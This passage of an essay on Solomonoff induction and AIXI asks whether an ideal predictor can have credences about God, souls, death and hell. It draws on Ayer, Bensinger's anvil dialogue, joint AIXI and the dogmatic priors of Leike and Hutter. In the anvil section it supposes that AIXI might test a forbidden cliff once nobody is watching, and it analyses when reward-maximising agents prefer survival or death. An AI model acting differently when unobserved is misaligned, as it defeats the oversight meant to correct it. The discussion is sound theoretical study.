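- A soul is an extra ingredient that accompanies a person. Only Q has souls, so the credence is 1/5.
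- A soul must be able to affect what a person does. The numbers in Q are idle bookkeeping, so the credence is 0.
- A soul is the organisation that makes a body a living one, roughly as Aristotle held. P and Q both simulate living people, so the credence is 1.

The agent's weights and evidence are the same in all three cases. Solomonoff's theory contains no rule of this kind, and unlimited computation would not produce one. The agent can work out everything a program does, but a line that multiplies two numbers could still represent either a force or the price of some apples. Adding the comment "this part is God" would not change how the program runs.

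A rule for God is even harder to write. If the rule requires omniscience, no program qualifies, because no program can be omniscient. A looser rule might count any powerful being who starts a universe. A classical theist could object to both rules, because classical theists believe God is the reason there is a universe and not one of the things in it. God would then correspond to no part of any program, and would be more like whatever keeps the program running, which every program needs equally.

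The physicist's toy theory in *Information-theoretic idealism* (2024) treats the self as fundamental and the external world as emergent, the opposite of the realist's view. If infinitely clever scientists were given Earth, frozen in time, they could use the information in it to build a synthetic universe around it that gave almost identical predictions about its future. So a plausible version of the rest of the universe is, in a sense, a property of the information in Earth. If this theory is right, a predictor of observations leaves out less than the realist thinks. But idealism and realism can predict the same observations, so a pure predictor has no credence in idealism either.

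### Gods whose acts no program can produce

Some gods would make an observable difference but correspond to no program. Suppose God gives a sign every day, left or right, according to a plan that no computer could calculate. Each finite run of these signs has a program that prints it, so the agent never sees a sign it had ruled out, but no program prints the whole infinite sequence. If the signs also have no statistical pattern that a program could exploit, the agent will predict them about as well as someone guessing by coin flip. It has no hypothesis that matches God's plan, and its closest one is that the signs are random.

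Before he drew up his list, Wei Dai (2005) described a similar case in *is induction unformalizable?*. In his story, aliens tell us that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell us halting oracles, which are boxes that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. Our scientists test a free sample in every way they can and find no mistakes. But an AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud uses a Solomonoff-style prior, which gives halting oracles zero probability. It concludes that the sample has been right by pure chance and forbids the sale. If an omniscient God answered the same questions through a prophet, the AI would attribute those correct answers to chance too.

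Dai thinks that enough evidence could convince people the boxes exist, so this prior fails to capture how we learn. Giving the agent a more powerful reference machine, with a halting oracle built in, leaves a similar problem, because the new machine can't express a device that determines which of the new machine's own programs stop. Dai had earlier suggested measuring complexity by the length of a description in set theory, but that leaves out a device that can decide every statement of set theory. The difficulty is general, because Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth shows that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own sentences. Whatever language the agent's hypotheses use, it can't describe a being who knows every truth in that language.

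One objection in the discussion of Dai's list is that such a device may be impossible. If it had to answer questions about the universe it is in, someone could ask it whether a sentence is true that means, in effect, "the device will answer 'no'". Dai answers that his device needs to know only the truths of some logic simpler than the universe containing the device. An omniscient God would also have to know the truths about that universe, so the objection has more force against God than against the device, though God could avoid the contradiction by not answering.

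For a realist about programs, the weights cover all the ways the world could be, so the agent is certain that there is no halting oracle and no uncomputable God. On the other reading of the agent, it assigns no probability to either. One participant in the same discussion takes this second view of the aliens' device, saying that the method gives probabilities only to observations and that whether the aliens have an oracle is not an observation. The realist can therefore give the agent beliefs about the world only by making it dogmatic about what kind of world it is.

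### What the agent can predict without believing

Dai's AI is wrong to attribute the box's success to chance, at least if it has the unlimited computing power of an ideal agent. Suppose the AI observes only the box's answers about the first million programs on some list. Writing down how many of those programs stop takes about 20 bits. Given that number, a short program can run all million in parallel until that many have stopped, then report that the rest never will. So about 20 bits plus a fixed overhead are enough to reproduce every answer, whereas a million fair coin flips would match them all with probability 2^−1,000,000.

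The agent gives this string of answers a probability of at least 2^−(20 + overhead), so its total log loss is at most 20 bits plus the overhead. It loses at least 1 bit each time it gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 20 + overhead times in a million questions. The agent has many hypotheses that match an oracle's answers for a while and then fail, but none that amounts to an oracle.

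The agent also keeps its general guarantee that its total loss will never exceed a computable rival's by more than a fixed number of bits. This holds for every string, even one from an uncomputable source. If people who believe in the box predict by a method with weight 2^−500, they can never get more than 500 bits ahead of the agent. Sterkenburg separates this guarantee from the assumption that nature is computable and quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The guarantee requires only that the rivals' methods be computable, so it would hold even if God produced the data by an uncomputable method.

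The agent may also be able to learn from an incomputable source. Hutter describes a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it and the other bits are incomputable. The copying is obvious to a person, but in 2009 nobody knew whether Solomonoff's method would learn it. The guarantee limits only the total loss, so the agent might do well on the incomputable bits and badly on the copies. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that the method does learn such patterns if its probabilities for the next bit are rescaled to add up to 1, and that it can fail without the rescaling. If the incomputable bits were prophecies and the copies were the events they foretold, the rescaled agent would learn to rely on the prophecies, even though no program could generate them.

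Critics say that the agent still fails to draw some inferences that people would. In the gamma-ray discussion, one participant imagines that the aliens sell us a sheet of paper instead of a box. It shows a thousand binary digits, supposedly the start of Chaitin's omega, the probability that a randomly chosen program stops. People confirm the first few digits and then a few more over the next generations, each harder to check than the last. The participant thinks the agent would give every further digit even odds of being 0 or 1, while people would grow more confident that the whole page is correct.

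That seems wrong for digits that someone will check, because "the confirmed digit matches the page" is a short rule, like the copying in Hutter's sequence. The objection is stronger for digits that nobody will ever check. Each is either right or wrong, and people who trust the page have a belief about them, perhaps a true one, even though they can never win a bet with it. The agent has no such belief, because it has nothing to predict.

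Another participant answers that programs can reason with abstract theories, including theories about halting oracles, and that Solomonoff's method may favour such programs. This is true, but the agent gives a program weight for predicting well, so a program that reasoned from the premise that God exists would get the same weight whether or not the premise was true, as long as its predictions were the same.

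### Sentences that state no proposition

In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the English philosopher A. J. Ayer made a stronger claim, about language rather than one kind of agent. He held that a sentence states something only if it is true or false by definition or if some observation would be relevant to whether it is true. In his view, "There is a transcendent god" meets neither condition, so it states nothing, and nobody can show that such a god's existence is even probable. Ayer distinguished his position from atheism, since "there is no god" would also state nothing, and from agnosticism, since agnostics think there is a real question to be unsure about.

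If Ayer was right, an ideal agent can have a credence in every proposition and none about God. A credence of 0 would be as much of a mistake as 0.3. But Ayer's criterion doesn't make every religious sentence meaningless. If someone uses "Jehovah is angry" so that thunder alone makes it true, then on Ayer's account it just means that it is thundering, and Solomonoff's agent can predict thunder.

The usual objection to Ayer's criterion is that it fails its own test, since no observation bears on it. Ayer later presented it as a definition, but a theist can reject it. John Hick argued in 1960 that Christian belief passes the test anyway. In his example, two people walk the same road, and one believes that it leads to a Celestial City. They may expect the same things along the way, but if the city is there, they will both find out when they turn the last corner.

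Some LessWrong writers have revived a version of Ayer's view. *This Territory Does Not Exist* holds, with some caveats, that beliefs which don't affect what anyone expects to observe are meaningless. A sequel, *The Short Case for Verificationism*, argues that Tegmark's multiverse of all mathematical structures is possible, so we can't know that we are not in it. It adds that if we are in it, claims about what our world contains are meaningless, because we exist in many different worlds at once. This shows at most that nobody can know such claims to be meaningful. An agent unsure whether it is in the multiverse could still have a credence about what its world contains, conditional on not being in the multiverse.

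The argument about Solomonoff's agent does not depend on Ayer's criterion. "These people have idle souls" may be meaningful and true even if a particular machine for predicting observations cannot represent it.

### Where a figure of 2% could come from

People do give numbers for such claims. *Can we always assign, and make sense of, subjective probabilities?* by Michael Aird discusses an example from Chris Smith in which Kyle, an atheist, puts the chance of an all-powerful god at 2%. Kyle has no experience of other realities, some with gods and some without, and probably couldn't explain why he didn't choose 4% or 0.5%. Smith suspects that other atheists would say 10%, 1% or 0.001%.

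Aird thinks Kyle's number can mean something. If the god would make some observable difference, Kyle can collect similar claims from the past and count how many turned out to be true. Suppose all 18 he finds were false. Laplace's rule of succession adds 1 to the number of successes and 2 to the number of cases, which gives 1/20, or 5%. Kyle can then adjust this for how well the claim fits physics, how simple it is and whether people would believe it even if it were false.

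The result depends heavily on which claims Kyle counts as similar. If he includes claims about invisible things that turned out to exist, such as germs, atoms and radio waves, 3 of the 21 claims were true and the rule gives 4/23, or about 17%. Aird says he knows of no evidence that people can learn to give accurate probabilities for supernatural claims, but he knows of no strong reason to think they can't.

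Aird finds it much harder to defend probabilities for claims that could never affect the natural world, because there are no past cases to count. He is tempted to dismiss such claims as empty, but worries that some might matter anyway, such as claims about moral facts that have no physical effects. For these he relies, very tentatively, on simplicity and on asking which bets feel equally good. One commenter replies that rational choice requires probabilities only for the experiences that would follow each action. People would then be much like Solomonoff's agent, and would need no credence about souls that never affect experience.

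### A range instead of a number

Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and others proposed that an agent with little evidence should have a set of credences rather than a single one. James Joyce, who gave the accuracy argument for the probability axioms, has also defended the idea. The agent updates every member of the set by conditionalisation. Smith's atheists could adopt a range from 0.001% to 10% and so avoid pretending that 2% is better than 4%.

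Suppose they then observe something 100 times as probable if God exists as if he doesn't. This widens the range, raising the bottom to about 0.1% and the top to about 92%. Two more independent observations of the same strength would narrow it to between 91% and almost 100%. If the claim makes no difference to what they observe, the range never changes.

An agent might express complete ignorance about a claim by adopting every credence between 0 and 1, but then it can't learn from evidence that falls short of proof or refutation. Each possible posterior comes from some prior in the set, so the range after updating still runs from 0 to 1. To learn, the agent has to rule out some credences before it sees any evidence, and it needs a reason for choosing which ones.

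Adam Elga objects that ranges also permit foolish choices. An agent might have a credence range of 0.1 to 0.8 for the claim that a creator will reveal itself this century. One bet loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. A second bet wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet has a negative expected value on some credence in the range, so many versions of the proposal permit the agent to turn down both, even when it knows that both will be offered.

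A pure predictor's probabilities limit the range of coherent credences in some metaphysical claims but not others. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.01 to some public sign, and a religion entails that the sign will appear. Anyone who adopts the agent's predictions and adds a credence in that religion must keep it at or below 0.01. If the sign could appear only if some god existed, their credence in that god must be at least 0.01. Any credence from 0 to 1 in idle souls, which make no observable difference, is consistent with everything the agent predicts.

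## Souls, death and the agent's picture of itself

A pure predictor may have no credence about souls, but AIXI also acts, and both its critics and its inventor call it a Cartesian dualist. René Descartes held that the mind is outside the physical world and moves the body from there, and AIXI is related to its environment in much the same way. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses the buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating them. Events on the screen affect which buttons the player presses, but nothing in the game can change how the player thinks.

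### A built-in assumption

Every environment AIXI considers takes AIXI's actions as input from outside and includes no cause for them. When AIXI plans ahead, it assumes that it will still choose the best available action at every later step, whatever happens to the machine that runs it.

This differs from having a credence in souls. An agent with a credence of 0.3 that it has a soul also has a credence of 0.7 that it doesn't, and evidence can shift weight between the two. AIXI considers no environments in which its choices are physical events, so no evidence can shift weight towards that possibility. A human dualist who was certain of having a soul could at least understand the materialist's view and give it a credence of 0, whereas AIXI can't represent that view at all.

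AIXI's dualism also places only AIXI's own mind outside physics, while someone who believes that people have souls places every human mind there. To AIXI, other people are part of the environment, and it predicts their behaviour with the same programs that predict the weather.

Adding more environments of the same kind would not give AIXI an exact model of itself. AIXI is less computable than its environments, so none of them can contain an exact copy of it. Even if AIXI found its hardware and read the blueprints, it would still have no hypothesis that fully describes what the hardware does.

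### The anvil

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that this makes AIXI the wrong ideal to build towards. In the standard example, a robot controlled by AIXI drops an anvil on its own computer to see what will happen. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) develops the argument as a dialogue with an imaginary defender of AIXI who keeps proposing fixes.

The defender first suggests a scanner that reports the state of each of AIXI's transistors. Bensinger replies that AIXI could learn to predict the scanner's readings and still be confident that damage to the transistors would never corrupt its memories. The defender then suggests training AIXI by punishing it whenever it approaches a cliff. It should learn to stay away, and it is extremely good at generalising from one danger to the next. But AIXI might notice that the punishments come only when someone's hand is near the punishment button, and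 test the cliff once nobody is watching. It might also suspect that there is a large reward at the bottom, and small punishments near the edge are not evidence against that.

A third repair is to add hypotheses in which the observations stop, or in which AIXI sees the word "DEATH" forever. Bensinger objects that a program that reproduces everything AIXI has seen and then switches to "DEATH" is always longer than some program that reproduces the same data and carries on. If AIXI has never experienced the destruction of its body, it has no data to offset the extra length. He compares AIXI to someone who keeps getting burned and cut in unlikely ways while making toast. That person has reason to expect another injury, but hardly any reason to expect the next slice to end the universe.

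AIXI might even expect to keep acting after the anvil falls, in our world or in "some afterlife world". It might think it could lift heavier objects by telepathy once its clumsy robot body was gone. Bensinger compares AIXI to people who think that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete brain damage frees it.

He argues that the fault arises because AIXI can consider every physical hypothesis but not every indexical one, meaning a hypothesis about which part of the world it is. A human who sees an anvil kill someone can conclude that anvils are dangerous to creatures like themselves. AIXI cannot, because it treats the death as one more observation about the environment, where nothing counts as a creature like AIXI.

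### What AIXI could learn anyway

Several respondents grant that AIXI can't represent its own physical nature but deny that this would make it reckless. A commenter on Bensinger's post points out that in some of the environments AIXI considers, its actions have effects only up to a certain moment. AIXI could therefore learn that dropping an anvil on a certain computer would end its influence over its rewards, which would be enough reason to protect the computer. Another commenter imagines that AIXI finds a machine whose outputs always match its own actions. AIXI could change one unimportant output, see that the effects match the machine's output rather than the action it chose, and become careful with the machine. Bensinger accepts this scenario but says AIXI would treat the machine as a useful tool, and that people experiment more freely on tools than on themselves.

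In a comment on the dialogue, Cole Wyeth reports that Hutter expects AIXI to form a model of itself by watching itself act, much as people see their own hand holding the pen when they write. The model would include AIXI's hardware, except perhaps the part that produces the actions.

Commenters also disagree about which programs are short. One argues that a program that simulates physics needs extra code to continue AIXI's experience after its computer is destroyed. Another replies that every program AIXI gives much weight to already singles out that computer, because it has to read AIXI's observations from somewhere. Both points seem right, but the second doesn't give AIXI a reason to expect an afterlife. A program that reads the signal from a particular cable can keep reading that cable after the anvil cuts it, but there will be no signal. Switching to a view of another world would take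 more code. If the shortest programs work this way, AIXI would expect darkness and no reward, and would avoid the anvil without any concept of its own death.

Human behaviour suggests that people can believe in an immortal soul and still be careful. One commenter notes that religious people wear helmets and go to hospital. Another says that his children would have killed or maimed themselves long ago if their parents had not watched them. Bensinger replies that children make such mistakes because they lack data, whereas AIXI's mistake comes from its prior, which is what he objects to. The comments therefore do not refute his main point, but they weaken the prediction about the anvil, at least if AIXI has been able to learn from less destructive accidents.

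### Predicting its own actions

The most direct way to remove the assumption is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which applies the Solomonoff prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts (observations paired with rewards). Each hypothesis now covers the agent's behavior as well as the world's, and one program can produce both.

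This changes how the agent chooses. Suppose it gives two hypotheses a weight of 1/2 each. In the first, it gives to charity with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. In the second, it gives with probability 0.1 and gets nothing whatever it does. Ordinary AIXI expects 0.5 from either action, because it doesn't treat its own action as evidence about which world it is in. Joint AIXI does, so if it gives, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9, and so does its expected reward. If it keeps the money, both fall to 0.1. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. A believer in predestination who does good works because they are a sign of having been chosen reasons the same way.

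Joint AIXI can fail in a very simple environment. The possible actions are 0 and 1, there is nothing to observe, and the reward always equals the action just taken. Ordinary AIXI gives this copying rule some fixed weight, say 1/1,000. It then assigns the whole run of rewards a probability of at least 1/1,000, however long the run and whatever the actions. Wyeth and Hutter adapt the 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane to show that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never settles on the copying rule, and its probability for the same rewards falls towards 0.

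The proof uses adversarial actions, the worst possible ones for the learner. Wyeth and Hutter use the worst case because joint AIXI's real choices come from a process outside its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about them. Joint AIXI might never choose this sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether it behaves well in practice.

As in the 2011 result, rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 (normalisation) removes the failure. The agent then learns any deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever actions it takes. Its probability for the correct next percept approaches 1, as long as the percepts never stop. Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

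Joint AIXI also treats something close to dualism as a hypothesis. Its hypotheses include a mixture in which one program generates the actions, another generates the percepts, and the two programs are independent. Suppose the first takes 300 bits and the second 1,000, while a single program that produces the agent as part of its world takes 1,050. If both accounts fit the history equally well, the agent favours the single program by 250 bits. An agent of this kind could come to believe that it and the world have a common source. Even its credence in the two independent programs is not quite a credence in souls, because two unconnected machines are also independent without being immaterial.

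### Agents inside their own hypotheses

Joint AIXI still can't describe itself exactly, because it is harder to compute than anything it considers. In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found a way around this using reflective oracles, which answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then print the opposite, so the oracle answers at random in such a case. If it answers 0 half the time and 1 half the time, the program also prints each half the time, and neither answer was more likely to be right.

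With a reflective oracle, an AIXI-like agent can have hypotheses that contain agents just like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate the oracle ever more closely. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would think about improving its own hardware.

*Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, defines Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on its prediction of what it will do afterwards. It is still slightly dualist, because its prior treats the agent and the environment as independent. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring moved furthest from dualism in 2012, with an agent that is only a collection of bits on the same tape as the rest of the universe. An anvil can destroy that agent, but Wyeth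 and Hutter doubt that a model with so few assumptions is a useful theory of intelligence.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) combine several of these ideas in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Each hypothesis their agents consider is a universe that includes the agent itself. They use reflective oracles to construct a class of universes that contains the true one, even when the true universe holds other agents of the same kind. This property, called a grain of truth, ensures that the agents' predictions converge on what happens.

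These agents can use what they know about similar agents to learn about themselves, and the reverse, which Bensinger said AIXI could not do. A universe is shorter to describe when its agents are similar, so a prior that favours short programs already favours universes where the agent resembles its neighbours. In one example, two copies of an agent must each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each earns a higher reward by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. An agent that knows it is facing its copy expects them both to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

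A universal agent therefore need not assume dualism. An embedded agent can still consider a universe in which its mind runs on a separate program that sends instructions to its body. Such a universe usually has a longer description, but the agent gives it some weight, which evidence can change.

### Probability that goes missing

AIXI does have something that might represent its death. The Solomonoff prior is only a semimeasure, so the probabilities of the strings that continue a string *x* by one symbol can add up to less than the probability of *x* itself. Suppose that three programs are consistent with what the agent has seen. One has half the weight and prints 0 next, one has a quarter and prints 1, and one has a quarter and runs forever without printing anything more. The agent gives 0 a probability of 1/2 and 1 a probability of 1/4, and the remaining 1/4 is missing. For an agent that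 also acts,

missing probability = 1 − Σ P(next percept, given the history and the action)

where the sum runs over all possible percepts. Because of the halting problem, nobody can remove the silent programs from the list.

Wyeth cites these programs against Bensinger. Standard AIXI already considers histories that come to an end, without anyone adding a symbol for death.

### Missing probability as death

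Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. AIXI chooses each action based on a history that ends in a percept. If no percept arrives, it can't act again, which they call death.

They prove that an agent of this kind values death exactly as it would value an endless state with zero reward. The proof adds a percept that has a reward of 0 and repeats forever, and gives it all the missing probability. Once a history has ended, it adds nothing more to the expected total in the original environment and 0 at every step in the new one, so every plan is worth the same in both.

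Whether the agent prefers life to death therefore depends on the range of its rewards. If staying alive brings an average reward of 0.4, the agent prefers to live, because death is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the average for staying alive to −0.6 but leaves death at 0, so the agent then prefers to die. The same subtraction would not change the preferences of an agent whose probabilities add up to 1. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, as they usually do, nothing can be worse than death, and the worst possible hell, an eternity of reward 0, would be exactly as bad.

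AIXI also grows more confident of its survival the longer it lives, even in a dangerous world. Suppose the true environment kills the agent with probability 0.1 at each step, and the agent initially gives equal weight to this environment and to a normalised version that never kills but is otherwise identical. The agent survives each step with probability 0.9 in the first environment and 1 in the second.

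| Steps survived | Share of agents in the dangerous environment still alive | Credence that the environment is dangerous | Estimated chance of dying at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

Only the agent's own death would be evidence for the dangerous environment over the safe one, and the agent can't learn from that. Martin and colleagues prove that as long as AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of its chance of dying goes to 0 in any computable environment, however dangerous. The agent is updating correctly. If equal numbers of agents start in each environment, about 99.5% of those alive after 50 steps are in the safe one. The rest are wrong to think they are probably safe, and they grow more confident with each step they survive.

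This confidence is only about surviving the actions the agent actually takes. Suppose walking is safe and jumping off a cliff is certain death. An agent that always walks sees what it would see if jumping were harmless, so its credence that the cliff is deadly never falls relative to its credence that the cliff is harmless. It can be sure that it will live forever and still think that a jump would kill it. To become convinced that it is immortal, it would have to take deadly risks and survive them.

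### Missing probability as ignorance

The weak point in the death reading is the link between a program that stops printing and a broken computer. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) write in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. A program may stop printing because of a quirk in its code while the agent is in no danger.

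Wyeth and Hutter propose that the missing probability could instead represent total ignorance of what comes next. The agent then has a set of probability distributions, one for each possible way of assigning the missing probability. In the example with three programs, its credence that the next symbol is 0 ranges from 1/2 to 3/4, and its credence that it is 1 ranges from 1/4 to 1/2. To act, the agent needs a rule for choosing between plans given these ranges. They use the Choquet integral, which here amounts to judging each plan by its lowest expected value across the set.

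If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is zero reward forever, and each plan has the same value under both readings. An agent that expects nothing after a certain point therefore behaves just like one that has no idea what to expect and assumes the worst.

The readings come apart in what Wyeth and Hutter call the "perilous" environment. The agent can choose action 1, which pays 1, or action 2, which pays 2 but ends the interaction with probability 1/2 before the payment arrives. Rewards count for half as much at each step, starting with a factor of 1/2. On the standard calculation, which matches the death reading, the two policies are worth

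always action 1: 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

always action 2: 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent plays safe. On the ignorance reading, the risky policy is worth more than 2/3, because 0 is not a possible reward in this environment. The worst that can follow the break is a reward of 1 at every step. The agent is therefore sure of at least 1 in total, plus an extra 1 at each step where the payment of 2 arrives, which adds 1/3. The risky policy is worth 4/3, and the agent takes the risk.

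Negative rewards can reverse the effect. If rewards run from −1 to 0 and life brings −0.6 on average, an agent on the death reading wants to die, since death is worth 0. On the ignorance reading with the Choquet rule, the agent assumes the worst about what follows, −1 forever, so it stays alive. Hamlet puts up with his troubles for much the same reason. But Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and suggest that someone might find a principled way to normalise instead.

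### What either reading implies about survival

On the death reading, death is by definition the end of the agent's percepts, so the agent can't survive it. But the agent can have a credence that its percepts will continue after something destroys its body. Suppose that, as the anvil falls, AIXI gives a probability of 0.2 to no further percepts, 0.5 to endless darkness with zero reward, and 0.3 to a new world with positive rewards. Its credence that percepts will continue is 0.8, but only the 0.3 for the new world can make the anvil attractive. To a person, an eternity of conscious darkness seems very different from not existing. AIXI has separate credences in the two, but it would never give up any reward to have one instead of the other.

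Taken literally, the ignorance reading has the stranger consequence that the agent is certain its experience will never end and unsure only of what that experience will be like. Every distribution in the agent's set is over endless sequences, so each assigns the missing 0.2 to some way for experience to continue. The agent's credence in a pleasant new world could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5, but its credence that there will be further percepts is 1.

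Normalisation has the same effect, since it leaves no missing probability. In the copying environment, normalised joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward approaches 1, so the unnormalised agent's probability for the wrong reward must approach 0. Only missing probability can then keep the unnormalised agent's predictions from settling. On the death reading, that agent fails to learn the rule because it keeps expecting that it might die, and normalisation fixes this by making it certain that it won't.

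None of this is evidence for an afterlife. AIXI's credence in a new world after the anvil depends on the reference machine, because it comes from the lengths of the programs that produce such a world. If the percepts do stop, the agent can never lower that credence.

### Survival without a soul

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger 2017, a revision of a 2014 draft) applies the Solomonoff prior to minds. AIXI's hypotheses predict a stream of sensory data. Leuenberger points out that damage to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same, so sensory data can't be the whole of experience. He replaces sensory data with mind-states, each of which encodes the condition of an entire brain at one moment. A program for a human mind-state typically consists of the laws that generate the universe and instructions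 for finding that brain within it.

The theory assigns a weight to each possible mind-state *b* from the standpoint of the current one, *a*. This weight measures how much *a* should care about the pleasure or suffering in *b*, and up to a constant factor it is

weight of *b* given *a* ≈ 2^(−K(*b* | *a*))

where K(*b* | *a*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *b* when it has *a* to work from. States that are similar in this sense count for more. They need not belong to the same body, so the formula can also give weight to other people's experiences. If other people's future states have nearly as much weight as one's own, Leuenberger concludes, utilitarianism is more rational than egoism.

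Leuenberger applies the formula to a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A machine scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars. Some people would call this a fast way to travel, and others would call it death. Leuenberger divides the average weight of the traveller's later mind-state with the machine by its average weight without the machine. The trip is acceptable if the ratio is close to 1, and in this sense equivalent to suicide if it is close to 0. Suppose the later state takes 500 bits without the machine. If it takes 501 bits with the machine, the ratio is about 1/2, and if it takes 520 bits, the ratio is about one in a million. The same test applies to copying a mind onto a computer and destroying the brain, and in principle it could apply to a resurrected body.

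The weighting also changes the probability that we live in a simulation. Nick Bostrom argued that if simulated people greatly outnumber real ones, we are probably simulated. Leuenberger multiplies the number of people in each group by a factor for how easily a program can locate minds of that type. If there are 1,000 simulated people for every real one, but locating a simulated mind takes 10 more bits, the two effects nearly cancel and the probability of being simulated is about 49%.

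On this theory, the traveller can survive without a soul travelling to Mars. Someone who thinks survival requires this will reject the test, because a teleporter that moved the soul and one that left it behind would get the same ratio if the replicas' brains were identical. Leuenberger also admits that nobody can yet calculate the numbers, and that no experiment could test a theory of this kind, since a person's only evidence is their current mind-state. He infers that such a theory can never be improved and might be the ultimate one on its subject. But experiments also can't check the choice of reference machine. Two reference machines could lead to opposite conclusions about whether to take the trip, and the replica would arrive on Mars with the same memories in either case.

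## How a credence in hell or heaven changes what an agent does

A credence that no evidence can test may still determine how an agent behaves. For AIXI, hell is an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever, and heaven is one that gives a reward of 1 forever. Both can be described with very little code, so AIXI gives each some weight. Leike and Hutter (*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, 2015) proved that a prior with enough weight on hell can make AIXI follow almost any rule, even a pointless one.

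### A prior that enforces obedience

Suppose the rule is to ring a bell at every step. Ringing it earns a reward of 0.3 each time, and pulling a lever beside it would earn 0.9. Leike and Hutter's construction, which they call the dogmatic prior, works for any rule that a computer can follow:

1. Start with an ordinary universal prior. Averaging all its environments by weight gives a single combined environment, the mixture.
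2. Define a punishing environment. As long as the agent rings the bell, this environment produces the same observations and rewards as the mixture, with the same probabilities. Once the agent does anything else, every reward from then on is 0.
3. Choose a small number e. Give the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the mixture a weight of e/2.

Every environment that had a positive weight before still has one, so the new prior is also universal. The punishing environment's share of the total weight is 1/(1 + e), and the mixture's is e/(1 + e). These shares stay the same while the agent obeys, because everything it sees is equally probable in both environments, so it can get evidence against the threat only by disobeying.

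With e = 0.01, the punishing environment has a share of about 0.990 and the mixture about 0.0099. On a scale where hell is worth 0 and heaven is worth 1,

value of a forbidden action ≤ 0.990 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

Obedience has the same expected results in the punishing environment as under the mixture, so the threat does not lower the value of obeying. The agent therefore obeys as long as it expects obedience to be worth more than 0.01. Ringing the bell is worth 0.3, so it obeys. Even if the lever's value under the mixture were its true 0.9, the agent would value pulling it at only 0.0099 × 0.9, or about 0.009. The agent might disobey if the bell stopped giving rewards, because it would then have little reward to lose.

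This agent can still be good at predicting what it sees. AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the truth as it follows that policy. The agent learns how much reward the bell gives but nothing about the lever. A pure predictor with a badly chosen prior makes only a limited number of errors because of it. But an agent's actions also determine what data it gets, and Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. In one of their examples, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the rule it follows predicts only every third bit correctly. The dogmatic agent averages 1/3 and never switches to guessing at random, which would average 1/2.

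*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to agents whose hypotheses do not include the mixture. Each environment gets a twin that behaves identically as long as the agent obeys, but sends the agent to hell if it disobeys. The prior gives the twin much more weight than the original.

### Whether ordinary priors are like this

The theorem shows that an agent can be coherent, give weight to every computable environment, and still never give up an untestable dogma, but it doesn't show that a prior based on a natural programming language would contain such a dogma. Leike and Hutter say the machines they construct should count as unnatural. On an ordinary machine, a program that punishes pulling the lever has a counterpart of about the same length that punishes ringing the bell. The two threats roughly cancel unless someone builds a machine that gives one of them much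 more weight.

As with the machines that had a god built in, comparing how many extra bits each machine needs to imitate the other does not settle which one is unnatural. With e = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and a rule as simple as "ring the bell" adds few bits to what the ordinary machine needs to imitate the dogmatic one.

### Testing the threat

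Leike and Hutter trace the problem to a lack of exploration. Because AIXI discounts later rewards, it has to start collecting rewards early and may never try enough actions to correct its prior. One remedy is to make it explore more than it would if it only maximized expected reward.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies a simple way to do this. The agent picks one environment at random, with probabilities given by its current credences. It acts as if that environment were the true one for long enough to cover most of the rewards it cares about, then picks again. In the bell example, it picks the punishing environment about 99% of the time and keeps ringing the bell. In the other 1% or so of picks, it pulls the lever if that is the best action in the environment it picked. If it then receives any reward above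 0, it can permanently rule out the punishing environment.

Leike and colleagues prove that when an agent uses Thompson sampling, the expected gap between its prospects and the best available prospects shrinks to 0 in every environment it considers. Meulemans and colleagues mention Thompson sampling as a remedy for AIXI's bad priors. Another agent, Inq, explores more often when it expects to learn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves a stronger guarantee for Inq, provided that Inq does not look too far ahead.

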